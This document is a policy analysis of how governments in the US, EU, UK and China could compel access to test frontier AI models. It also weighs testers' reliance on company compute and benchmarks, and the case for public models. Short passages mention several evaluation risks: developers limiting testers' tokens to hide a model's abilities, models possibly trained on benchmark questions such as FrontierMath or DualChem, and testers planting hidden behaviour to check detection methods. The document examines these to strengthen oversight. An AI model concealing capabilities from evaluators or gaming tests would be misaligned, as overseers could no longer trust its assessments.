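American proposals differ over whether the government would test models itself or rely on private evaluators. The oldest of the four compared here is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in Congress from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The newest is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, as MeriTalk reported.

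The source for a third bill, from October, is Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays a Reuters report. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the fourth, the FRONTIER Act.

| Bill | Who tests | Which models | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Duties can begin with training | No release without taking part, and at least $1 million a day |
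| American AI Security Act | NSA | "Covered foundation models", which the Commerce Department would define | Before release or after a substantial change, for 30 days plus up to 30 more | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
| October 2026 bill | Independent evaluators | The most powerful models | Periodically | The Commerce Department can ask a judge to halt a model |
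| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Frontier models | Continuing assessments | The Commerce secretary can issue an emergency order |

The Risk Evaluation Act would give the government the deepest access. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the model's design on request. The Energy Department would run classified tests with skilled attackers and give each developer a report. It would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

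But the bill would punish developers for refusing to take part, not for failing a test. As written, it would let a developer that cooperated fully release a model that the department had found very dangerous. This fits the bill's purpose of collecting evidence for later laws, but it gives the public little protection in the meantime.

Its threshold would also miss some large models. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Mistral Large 4, with 52 billion active parameters, would pass the threshold only after training on about

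10<sup>26</sup> / (6 × 52 billion) ≈ 320 trillion tokens

That is probably many times more text than Mistral used. The Energy secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

The American AI Security Act would link testing to release much more directly. The NSA would get the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the NSA's access as "full", though that may not include the right to retrain the model. Representative Gottheimer thinks private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

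The October bill takes nearly the opposite approach and would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an immediate danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation. The government could stop a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. No department could suspend a model by itself. Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had made earlier in the year.

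A judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders, such as the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. But the government would have to prove an imminent danger using evidence from evaluators paid by the developer, which could be difficult without its own access to the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary act faster, including against models used only internally, but it too would leave routine checks to outside verifiers.

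Such verifiers need independence from the developer as well as access. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September 2026 that METR had investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that confidentiality agreements prevented METR's researchers from discussing parts of the work. A legal right of access could remove the need for an invitation, but Congress would also have to limit what such agreements can keep from the government.

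### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that the old Congress has not passed when the new one meets in January 2027 lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

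The Democrats cannot impose compulsory testing alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump could also veto a bill, and his June order explicitly avoided compulsory licensing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

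Two Republicans, Hawley and Lawler, have sponsored testing bills. In October Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, asked the administration to make CAISSI and the national laboratories federal testing sites. Cantwell's own framework would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk. She could now return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which would improve the proposal's chances.

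Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act and introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not endorsed her changes. Several committees claim authority over AI, and some of their incoming leaders oppose creating a single AI panel. A narrow law on incident reports and outside audits therefore seems more likely than one giving the government a general power to demand model weights.

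### State laws

California's and New York's frontier AI laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither gives the state a right to test models. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. State attorneys general can demand documents when they investigate a suspected breach, a power closer to the EU's Article 91 than to Article 92. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace all three states' frontier rules with federal ones, according to Trahan's office (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws.

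### The United Kingdom

No British law gives AISI a right to examine a model. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding. The government does not appear to have introduced such a bill by early December 2026.

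Some have pressed for a legal power to compel access to models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, has argued since 2024 that voluntary access is too weak a basis for AISI's work. In 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a bill that would require anyone training AI to let accredited outsiders audit their systems. Bills from individual members seldom become law without government support.

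The Online Safety Act 2023 offers a British precedent for a stronger power. It lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require an online service to demonstrate in real time how its algorithms work, and to run tests while officials watch remotely. Parliament could give AISI a similar right over frontier models. The law would also have to let AISI use versions of the models with safeguards off, because watching a company run a test would reveal much less.

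A British law compelling access to models would probably not have settled the dispute with the White House in September 2026. It would have forced companies to choose between two governments, and the US government has far more power over them. Such a law would be more useful against a developer that simply preferred not to have its model tested.

### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, companies do this before offering a chatbot to the public.

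Under Article 19, inspectors can also require companies to explain where their training data came from, how much they used, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. Companies must also provide "necessary" technical and data support. Officials must keep business secrets confidential. The article does not mention model weights or versions without safeguards, but its wording is broad enough that a company would find it hard to refuse a request for either.

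A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, set out the tests. Each company had to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Testers drew at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it was supposed to answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

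Many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination and personal rights, so a model could pass the assessment and still be very good at attacking computers. The company runs much of the assessment itself, although the authorities can check it. The Interim Measures exempt research and development if the company doesn't offer the service to the Chinese public, so they don't clearly cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally. China checks ordinary chatbots earlier than the EU does, but its published rules contain much less about testing dangerous capabilities.

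### Secrets, searches and property

Developers' most serious objection is that their weights could leak. Under EU rules, the Commission must assess experts' security before appointing them, and the experts must protect confidential material. These rules lower the risk, but it is safer still to leave the weights on the developer's machines and demand a copy only for tests that officials cannot run there, such as classified ones.

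In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally allows the government to demand business records if the demand is relevant and not too burdensome, but the company must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, with no chance to object first. The Court recognises exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms, but AI development is not among them.

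The Risk Evaluation Act would be vulnerable on this point because it provides no hearing before a developer has to hand over its weights, and the fines could grow by at least $1 million a day while the developer objected. Congress could fix this by letting a judge quickly review a disputed request and suspending the fines until the judge rules.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. But a pesticide maker that knowingly submitted data in return for permission to sell its product had no claim if the government then used the data as the law allowed. It could have a claim over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality.

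By this reasoning, Congress can probably make access a condition of releasing a model if it sets out the terms in advance. A demand for access to a model that the developer uses only internally would be harder to defend, because the developer gets no permission to sell in return. Even then, courts would usually award compensation rather than ban testing. But compensation for leaked weights could reach billions of dollars, which is another reason for the government to avoid copying them.

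### Developers abroad and published weights

A government cannot easily force a foreign company to open its data centre. The EU therefore requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and it bases fines on worldwide turnover. If a company still refuses, the EU can shut it out of the European market, but this works only if the company wants customers there.

Another government may also forbid the access. If the Commission had demanded access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, when the United States barred foreign nationals from them, the company would have faced a European fine if it refused and American penalties if it complied. To resolve the conflict, the two governments would have needed an agreement to let each other's testers in.

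Governments don't need a special power to test open-weight models after release, since anyone can download the weights. A legal power would still help officials get the training data, earlier versions and the developer's own test results. It would also help them test before publication, when they could still prevent the release. A recall afterwards would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The EU does not exempt open-weight models from its rules on systemic risk, according to Arab 48, and the Risk Evaluation Act expressly counts publishing a model as deploying it.

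### Deadlines that the testers might miss

Even a strong law achieves little if the government cannot carry out the tests. The American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model if the government failed to finish the review in time. Suppose that five developers each submitted six new or substantially changed models a year. On average, the number under review at any time would be

30 models × 30 days / 365 days ≈ 2.5

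or about five if the NSA always used its extension. If the agency had only one team, which took 30 days per model, it could finish about 12 reviews a year. The other 18 models could go out without a completed review. Developers could make this worse, even unintentionally, by submitting several models at once.

The clause is useful because it would stop an understaffed agency from blocking a safe model indefinitely, which would penalize companies for Congress's failure to fund the work. But checks would be weakest in the busiest periods, when several developers release more capable models. Congress could reduce this problem by allowing only a limited release after a missed deadline, for example to companies that protect critical infrastructure, until the NSA finished its work. It could also require the agency to publish how many deadlines it missed.

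The Risk Evaluation Act sets no deadline for individual tests, though the Energy Department would have to set up its programme within 90 days. The bill doesn't authorise any money for the programme.

In the EU, a lack of capacity would be harder to notice, because developers can release a model without waiting for the Commission, and the AI Office might never evaluate it. In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission can already demand access to a model's weights, but until those environments are ready it will have to run many tests on the developer's machines or through outside experts.

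## Reliance on computing, credits and tests supplied by AI companies

A testing body can depend on AI companies even if the law gives it access to their models. It may buy chips or cloud time from them, accept donated computing, use a developer's model for free, or use tests that a company wrote. These arrangements give the supplier very different amounts of influence, though critics often treat them all as one conflict of interest.

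### Buying at market price

A supplier has the least influence over a customer who pays. Britain bought Isambard-AI outright, so Nvidia cannot take its chips back if AISI publishes something unwelcome. Nvidia could delay the next order or be slow to help with software, but Britain has a contract and can buy from AMD instead.

Renting from a cloud provider gives the provider more power, since it can raise the price or end the service. The largest providers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do. A testing body may therefore have to rent computers from a company it examines.

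The UK government lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as industry partners of its AI Research Resource but does not describe what they contribute. Their known role is mostly to supply the equipment. Any discount they gave would be an in-kind contribution, but no figure appears to be public.

Some critics object even when the government pays companies for computing. Before the American National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) existed, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, told FedScoop that it would become "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". Her objection is about market power, and it applies even if no supplier influences a test result. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud said that none of the large companies thought any one of them should be the sole provider, according to FedScoop. Governments also have a financial reason to own machines. Wald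 said in an interview published by Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, that government computing cost about a seventh as much as commercial cloud credits if researchers used it continuously.

### Donated computing

A donor can choose how much to give, for how long and for what purpose. The NAIRR pilot is an example, and the NSF has published what each of the pilot's 28 outside partners offered. Seven put a dollar value on their gifts, for a total of about $57 million.

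| Giver | Contribution | Share of the $57 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, including $24 million in cloud computing | 52% |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to models | 35% |
| Datavant | $2.6 million in tools and staff time for linking private records | 5% |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million in teaching software and cloud resources | 4% |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model access | 2% |
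| Omidyar Network | $500,000 in computing and staff time | 1% |
| OpenMined | Up to $500,000 in cloud credits, plus privacy software | 1% |
| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU hours | No value given |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU hours | No value given |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | No value given |
| Hugging Face | 100 computing grants | No value given |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude for 10 climate researchers | No value given |
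| Cerebras, Groq, SambaNova | Use of their own AI hardware | No value given |
| HPE | Proposed supercomputer time, discounts and software | No value given |
| Databricks, Google, Lexset, Palantir, Weights & Biases | Software and data platforms | No value given |
| AMD, Intel | Training or technical help with their hardware | No value given |
| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | No value given |
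| Allen Institute for AI, IBM, MLCommons, Regenstrief Institute | Datasets, models or tests | No value given |

Nvidia and Microsoft account for 87 percent of the stated value. Voltage Park's gift, which the NSF says is for time on Nvidia's H100 chips, would add about $2.5 million if that time were valued at $2.50 an hour.

Estimates of the companies' share of the whole pilot vary widely. At the launch, Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that federal agencies and the private sector would contribute similar amounts, each in the tens of millions of dollars. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) put the pilot's budget at $140 million. If that budget included the companies' gifts, the gifts' stated value would be about 41 percent of it. UIDP's *NAIRR and Beyond* (2025), written by a consultant, gives $30 million from the NSF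 and $80 million a year from industry, which would make industry's share at least 73 percent. That is probably too high, because it leaves out other agencies' supercomputers and because Nvidia's $30 million covered two years, not one. A fair guess is that companies provided about half.

Some of the gifts came with conditions. OpenAI's first $1 million was for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society, and the rest was for certain colleges. Anthropic's gift was only for work on climate change, so researchers could not use it to look for dangerous behaviour in Claude. Sarah Myers West, also of the AI Now Institute, told Marketplace that free access often comes "with some strings attached". Such conditions can let a company steer research away from its own products without seeing any results.

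Donors also have commercial reasons to give. In NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, an Intel executive called the pilot a critical step in "driving usage" of hardware and software. Students who learn on one company's chips may later buy them.

The gifts continue in the permanent programme. In September 2026 the NSF said that the new operations centre would strengthen the partnership with private providers. The NSF also says that Nvidia is giving $77 million to a separate project to build open models for science, and that the NSF itself is giving $75 million. Nvidia's gift is larger than all the stated gifts to the pilot.

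Amazon provides £5 million in cloud credits for the Alignment Project, a research fund led by Britain's AISI, and has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would give the fund $7.5 million, so the fund depends partly on a company whose models AISI examines.

### Free use of the model under test

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have disclosed who pays for the tokens when it tests a closed model. AISI has published cost figures for its cyber runs, but they do not establish who paid.

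A developer that gives testers free access to a model can limit their tokens, slow their connection or end their access after the launch. A low token limit may suit the developer because it hides some of the model's ability from testers. Testers who pay for access still need the developer's permission to make dangerous requests if its normal terms forbid them.

Private evaluators disclose more about their reliance on AI companies. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several developers also gave METR free access for research when it was not evaluating a particular model. METR could lose that research access by annoying a developer, even if its formal evaluations continued.

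METR has become stricter about donations. Barnes described an earlier policy of accepting money from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It says it discloses any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. But its staff sort information about funding and relationships with developers into six levels of secrecy (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), so outsiders may not learn about every arrangement.

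Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no separate grants from companies it evaluates, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest. Apollo therefore avoids the kind of gift METR accepts from developers, but as a contractor it needs customers, while METR avoids depending on developers for income.

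Government money can also create conflicts of interest. AISI helps fund METR and planned to have it independently review AISI's July 2026 test runs. METR may well be the best-qualified reviewer, but it would be judging one of its funders.

### DualChem and other tests written by companies

A company that writes a test decides what the questions cover and which answers count as correct. If it also develops models or sells training data to developers, it or its customers could use the questions to train a model for the test.

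DualChem, Scale AI's set of 600 chemistry questions, came out of a research agreement that the company and the American testing centre announced in February 2025. Under such an agreement, American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not pay its partner. Scale therefore presumably paid its own costs, which would make DualChem an in-kind contribution.

The questions cover designing molecules, making them and handling chemical information. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. On average, the roughly 30 models answered about half the questions correctly. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team had expected models to refuse high-risk questions with little benefit more often than others, but found no such pattern.

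Scale says the government chose chemistry as the subject. That limits Scale's influence, since a company that picked the subject could avoid areas where its customers' models do badly. But Scale sells tests and would like more of this work. Its head of policy said the company could "build this over and over again" in any field the government wanted. Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale in 2025. There is no evidence that Meta has seen the questions. CAISSI could check for a leak by secretly writing 100 similar questions. If one company's models did much worse on those than on Scale's, CAISSI should suspect that the models had been trained on Scale's questions.

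OpenAI's access to a test has already caused a dispute. The company paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score, and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch withheld some as a check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, but for weeks readers of the test's results did not know about its role.

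### What it would cost to pay

Suppose a testing body examines 20 closed models a year. It gives each model three sets of tasks the size of AISI's cyber set, for a total of 1,065 runs of up to 50 million tokens. It also makes 20 attempts at simulated networks, with 100 million tokens each. If every run used its full allowance at the undiscounted list price of Claude Opus 5.5, each model would cost

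1,065 × $280 + 20 × $560 ≈ $309,000

or $6.2 million a year for all 20. If the task runs instead cost $10 each, as AISI's did on average, and the network attempts got the discount for stored text, each model would cost about $16,000 and the whole year about $300,000.

The body might also rent 64 chips for open-weight models, at about $1.4 million a year. It would pay authors $180,000 to $600,000 to replace one donated set of 600 questions, at the rough FrontierMath price of $300 to $1,000 per question mentioned earlier. Without company support, the body would spend about $1.9 million to $8.2 million a year in total, not including staff.

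AISI could afford this, since even the higher figure is about a tenth of its budget. The same bill would take between a fifth and four-fifths of CAISI's $10 million, so free tokens could matter a great deal there. However, the extra $16 million the administration has requested for the centre would cover the whole bill. The estimate will become too low if agents' tasks keep getting longer. With ten times as many tokens per run, the tokens alone could cost $62 million at the undiscounted price.

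### The argument from dependence

The argument that gifts corrupt oversight has four premises. The gift must matter to the testing body, the giver must be able to end it, the body must know this, and its findings must change as a result.

On this estimate, the gift's monetary value is minor for AISI and possibly large for CAISSI. Early access to models matters much more to both, because neither can buy it anywhere else.

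There is good evidence that companies can stop providing support. Nvidia pledged its contribution to the NAIRR for only two years, according to its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, though not because of anything AISI had found. Facebook is a clearer example of a company cutting off its critics. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Facebook said they had broken its privacy rules, while the researchers said it wanted to silence them.

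Testing bodies surely know they could lose access. METR and Apollo have written detailed rules about their relationships with developers, which would make little sense if they saw no risk. Staff can work out for themselves that a harsh report might lose them access, without any company having to threaten them.

The premise that company support changes evaluators' findings has the least evidence in AI. Nobody appears to have compared the results of evaluators who paid for access with those of evaluators who got it free. AISI's unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra is a single case against the premise.

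Other fields have studied for decades whether industry funding affects research findings. In a Cochrane review that combined the evidence on drug and medical device studies, Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27 percent more likely than other studies to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the articles written by people with links to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. The industry may have chosen people who already agreed with it, so the gap doesn't show how far money changed their views.

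An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about cause and effect. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the change in payment was not necessarily the main cause.

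The Gujarat auditors were more like Apollo, which needs paying customers, than like AISI, whose staff get the same salary whatever they find. The argument is therefore stronger for private evaluators than for governments. Any effect on a testing body would probably be subtler than a false result. Staff might choose a test less likely to embarrass the developer, stop elicitation a little early, or agree to leave out a detail at the developer's request.

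### Replies from defenders

Defenders of the gifts say that the public gains far more than the companies give. The NAIRR has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 85 percent of respondents named lack of funding as a top barrier, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025). This argument is good for general research, because Nvidia has little reason to care whether a student finds a flaw in a chatbot, even though it has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It is weaker for a testing body, because if the sums are small, the government can afford to pay them.

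A better reply is that AISI depends on the developer for access whether or not it pays. It could pay for every token and still be refused the next unreleased model or a version without safeguards, so free tokens add only a little to this dependence. That is probably true, but the dependence could still be harmful. A government worried about developers' influence should therefore probably deal with access before it deals with who pays for tokens.

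Defenders also argue that rules can protect the findings, and the Gujarat experiment supports them. But the rules have to cover publication as well as payment. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR prepared its 2026 report on risks from AI agents inside four companies by first writing a private report for each company. The company could then approve the use of non-public evidence. This arrangement gave METR deep access without any payment, but a company could use it to keep the most damaging evidence out of the public report.

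### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. Each test report could state who paid for the tokens, who wrote the questions and what the developer was allowed to remove. But it doesn't remove the developer's influence and may make it worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not correct for it enough.

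Paying AI companies list price would mean their help was no longer a gift, and AISI could start doing this immediately. But an unreleased model has no list price, so its developer could ask for any amount. CAISI would also have to cut staff to pay for the most expensive tests unless Congress gave it more money.

A company could instead give an independent fund a fixed grant for several years that the company cannot cancel. Testers would then have no reason to fear that a bad report would cut that year's budget. They would start to worry again as the renewal date approached, so a five-year grant is much better than a two-year one. The fund, not the donor, should also choose the research topics, which would prevent conditions like those on Anthropic's gift to the NAIRR.

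A levy solves the renewal problem because developers have to pay it whatever the testers find. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets its whole budget from fees on the firms it regulates. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05 percent of worldwide annual net income. For AI, a cap based on turnover would work better than one based on profit, because a developer that spends everything on computing may have no profit. The sums need not be large, since CAISI's whole budget, divided among the five developers that had agreements with it in May 2026, comes to $2 million each.

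Levies can still give an industry influence over its regulator. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and they negotiate with the agency over its deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Legislators should therefore set an AI levy that does not depend on how fast the testers work.

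The most useful remedy is a legal duty on developers to provide free access for testing, since this would secure access to the model as well as remove the charge for using it. At list price, the tests in the estimate above would cost a developer at most about $309,000 per model, and its own costs would be lower. The EU comes closest to imposing such a duty. The Commission can demand access under Article 92, though the article sets no price. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A law would need to require enough tokens and a fast enough connection for the tests, because a developer that disliked testing could otherwise comply by offering very little.

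A legal duty doesn't pay for staff, chips or new test questions, so a testing body would still need a levy or a public budget. A public budget could make it dependent on the government. Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers also need safeguards for their independence from governments. CAISI faces this risk because its budget is set each year and the White House limits what it publishes. A levy paid directly to the testing body, at a rate fixed for several years, would protect its budget from both the companies and the government.

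## Whether governments should train large models of their own

Some advocates of public AI want governments to build large models as well as test those built by others. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advised on GPT-NL, the Dutch public model, argues that people who only make rules for technology that others build "will always be chasing events" (Computer Weekly, *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, 2026).

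The argument is that a government that has trained a large model understands frontier models better and therefore oversees them better. Its staff would certainly learn something from the training, but this helps oversight only if the lessons apply to frontier models, reach the officials who test them, and would be harder to learn in some other way.

Governments also have reasons unrelated to oversight for training their own models. They may want a model that handles a small language well, helps local companies or lets scientists inspect it fully. They may also fear losing access to foreign models. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Switzerland's public model Apertus, gave this reason in autumn 2026. The article cites Anthropic's shutdown of its models that June. Any of these reasons could justify a public model even if overseers learned nothing from it.

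### What an overseer could learn from training

A developer saves checkpoints of a model throughout training and can test them in sequence to see whether an ability grows slowly or appears suddenly. A testing body usually gets only one or two late checkpoints. AISI has described how closely an early checkpoint resembles the final model as an open question, and officials who had followed a whole training run might be better able to judge this.

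They would also be harder to mislead about how much computing a training run used. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 20,000 chips of the type in Isambard-AI for 100 days and used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is under 5 percent of what the chips could do in that time. An engineer who knew that well-run training reaches 30 to 40 percent would suspect that the true figure was at least 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The reported figure is below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the suspected figure is above it.

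A government that trained a model would have all the training data. If a closed model answers a question about a dangerous virus, testers cannot tell whether it is repeating a passage from its training data or inferring the answer. With the data, they could search for the passage. If they found it, they could train another model without it and see whether the ability disappeared.

Finally, testers could build models with known flaws. A method for finding hidden behaviour is hard to check on a commercial model, because nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows what hidden behaviour the model has. If testers plant the behaviour themselves, they can count how often the method detects it and how often it raises a false alarm.

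### Training times on public machines

Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips can perform about 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with the two-byte numbers common in training. If the whole machine ran at 40 percent of that speed, it would deliver

5,448 × 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, xAI's leading model of July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to do that much computation. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which Isambard-AI could do in about three and a half months.

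The 40 percent is optimistic. Switzerland trained Apertus on the same type of chip, and Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, estimate that the larger version took 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 6 million GPU hours, which is 32 percent of the chips' peak speed. The 6 million hours exclude failures and downtime. With such overheads included, the team thought a realistic schedule was 90 days on 4,096 chips, which implies only 21 percent.

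The table applies these speeds to Isambard-AI and the 40 percent to two larger European machines. It treats the planned AI gigafactory's chips as no faster than today's, though they will probably be faster.

| Machine | Share of peak speed | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 40% | 3.5 months | over 7 years |
| Isambard-AI | 32% | 4.5 months | 9 years |
| Isambard-AI | 21% | 6.5 months | 14 years |
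| JUPITER (24,000 chips) | 40% | 24 days | 20 months |
| Planned gigafactory (100,000 chips) | 40% | 6 days | 5 months |

These times assume that nobody else uses the machine, and they cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. The FLOP figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outsiders' estimates. Calculating with one-byte numbers instead of two-byte numbers could shorten the times. The Apertus team tried this late in training and gained about 26 percent in speed, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the model's errors rose sharply, and the team went back to two-byte numbers.

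A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 350 million GPU hours at 40 percent of peak speed, or almost $900 million at the rental price of $2.50 an hour used earlier. That is more than ten times AISI's yearly budget. A run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $35 million. Britain could therefore train a model on the scale of early 2023 if it closed its largest research computer to everyone else for several months, but one on the scale of mid-2025 would take too long to be useful. Newer frontier models have probably used even more computing.

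### Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the model Apertus in September 2025. They trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each. Training the larger one took less than a seventieth of the computing estimated for Grok 4. Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company that supports the project, put the public contribution at over 10 million GPU hours for Apertus and related scientific models, which would cost about $25 million at the same rental price. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity complained about a cost of ten million Swiss francs.

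The project's most useful lesson for overseers is about memorisation. The Apertus team tried to stop its model from reproducing books or private documents from its training data by leaving about 2 percent of tokens out of what the model learned to predict. A formula based on the 50 preceding tokens determines whether each token is left out, so a passage has the same gaps each time it appears, and the model should never learn the whole passage word for word.

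To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from old books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the models the beginning of each passage and compared the continuations with the original. Even after 128 repetitions, the models on average reproduced the passages hardly any better than ones they had never seen. But they closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 passages, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts appear all over the web in slightly different layouts. An extra line break moves the gaps, so the models can learn from one copy the parts that were skipped in another.

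A regulator checking a developer's claim that its model does not reproduce protected text now knows to test the model on famous works that exist in many versions. The team could learn this because it controlled how often it inserted each passage in the training data, which a tester of a closed model cannot do. It also added a small amount of deliberately corrupted text and published that text, so researchers can now try methods for detecting tampering on a large model whose tampering is documented.

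Other lessons did not require training a model. For example, the team found that an automatic harm detector missed a violent threat in Portuguese but reacted strongly to the English translation, which matters for anyone who tests models in several languages. A tester could have found this with any multilingual model, or without using one at all.

The training run also showed that results from smaller models may not hold for larger ones. Near the end, the team gradually reduced the size of the adjustments to the weights, which normally produces a clear improvement. This helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 70-billion-parameter one. The team suspects that the adjustments had been too small from the start, but it had no time to check. Given this difference within a single project, officials should be careful about applying lessons from Apertus to a model that took at least 70 times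 as much computing.

The knowledge also has to reach the people who oversee AI. The technical report names about 100 contributors and advisers from universities, research institutes, the supercomputing centre and a law firm. None listed a regulator or testing body as an affiliation. Unless the government sends some of its own staff to work on a national model, the project can succeed without training any government testers.

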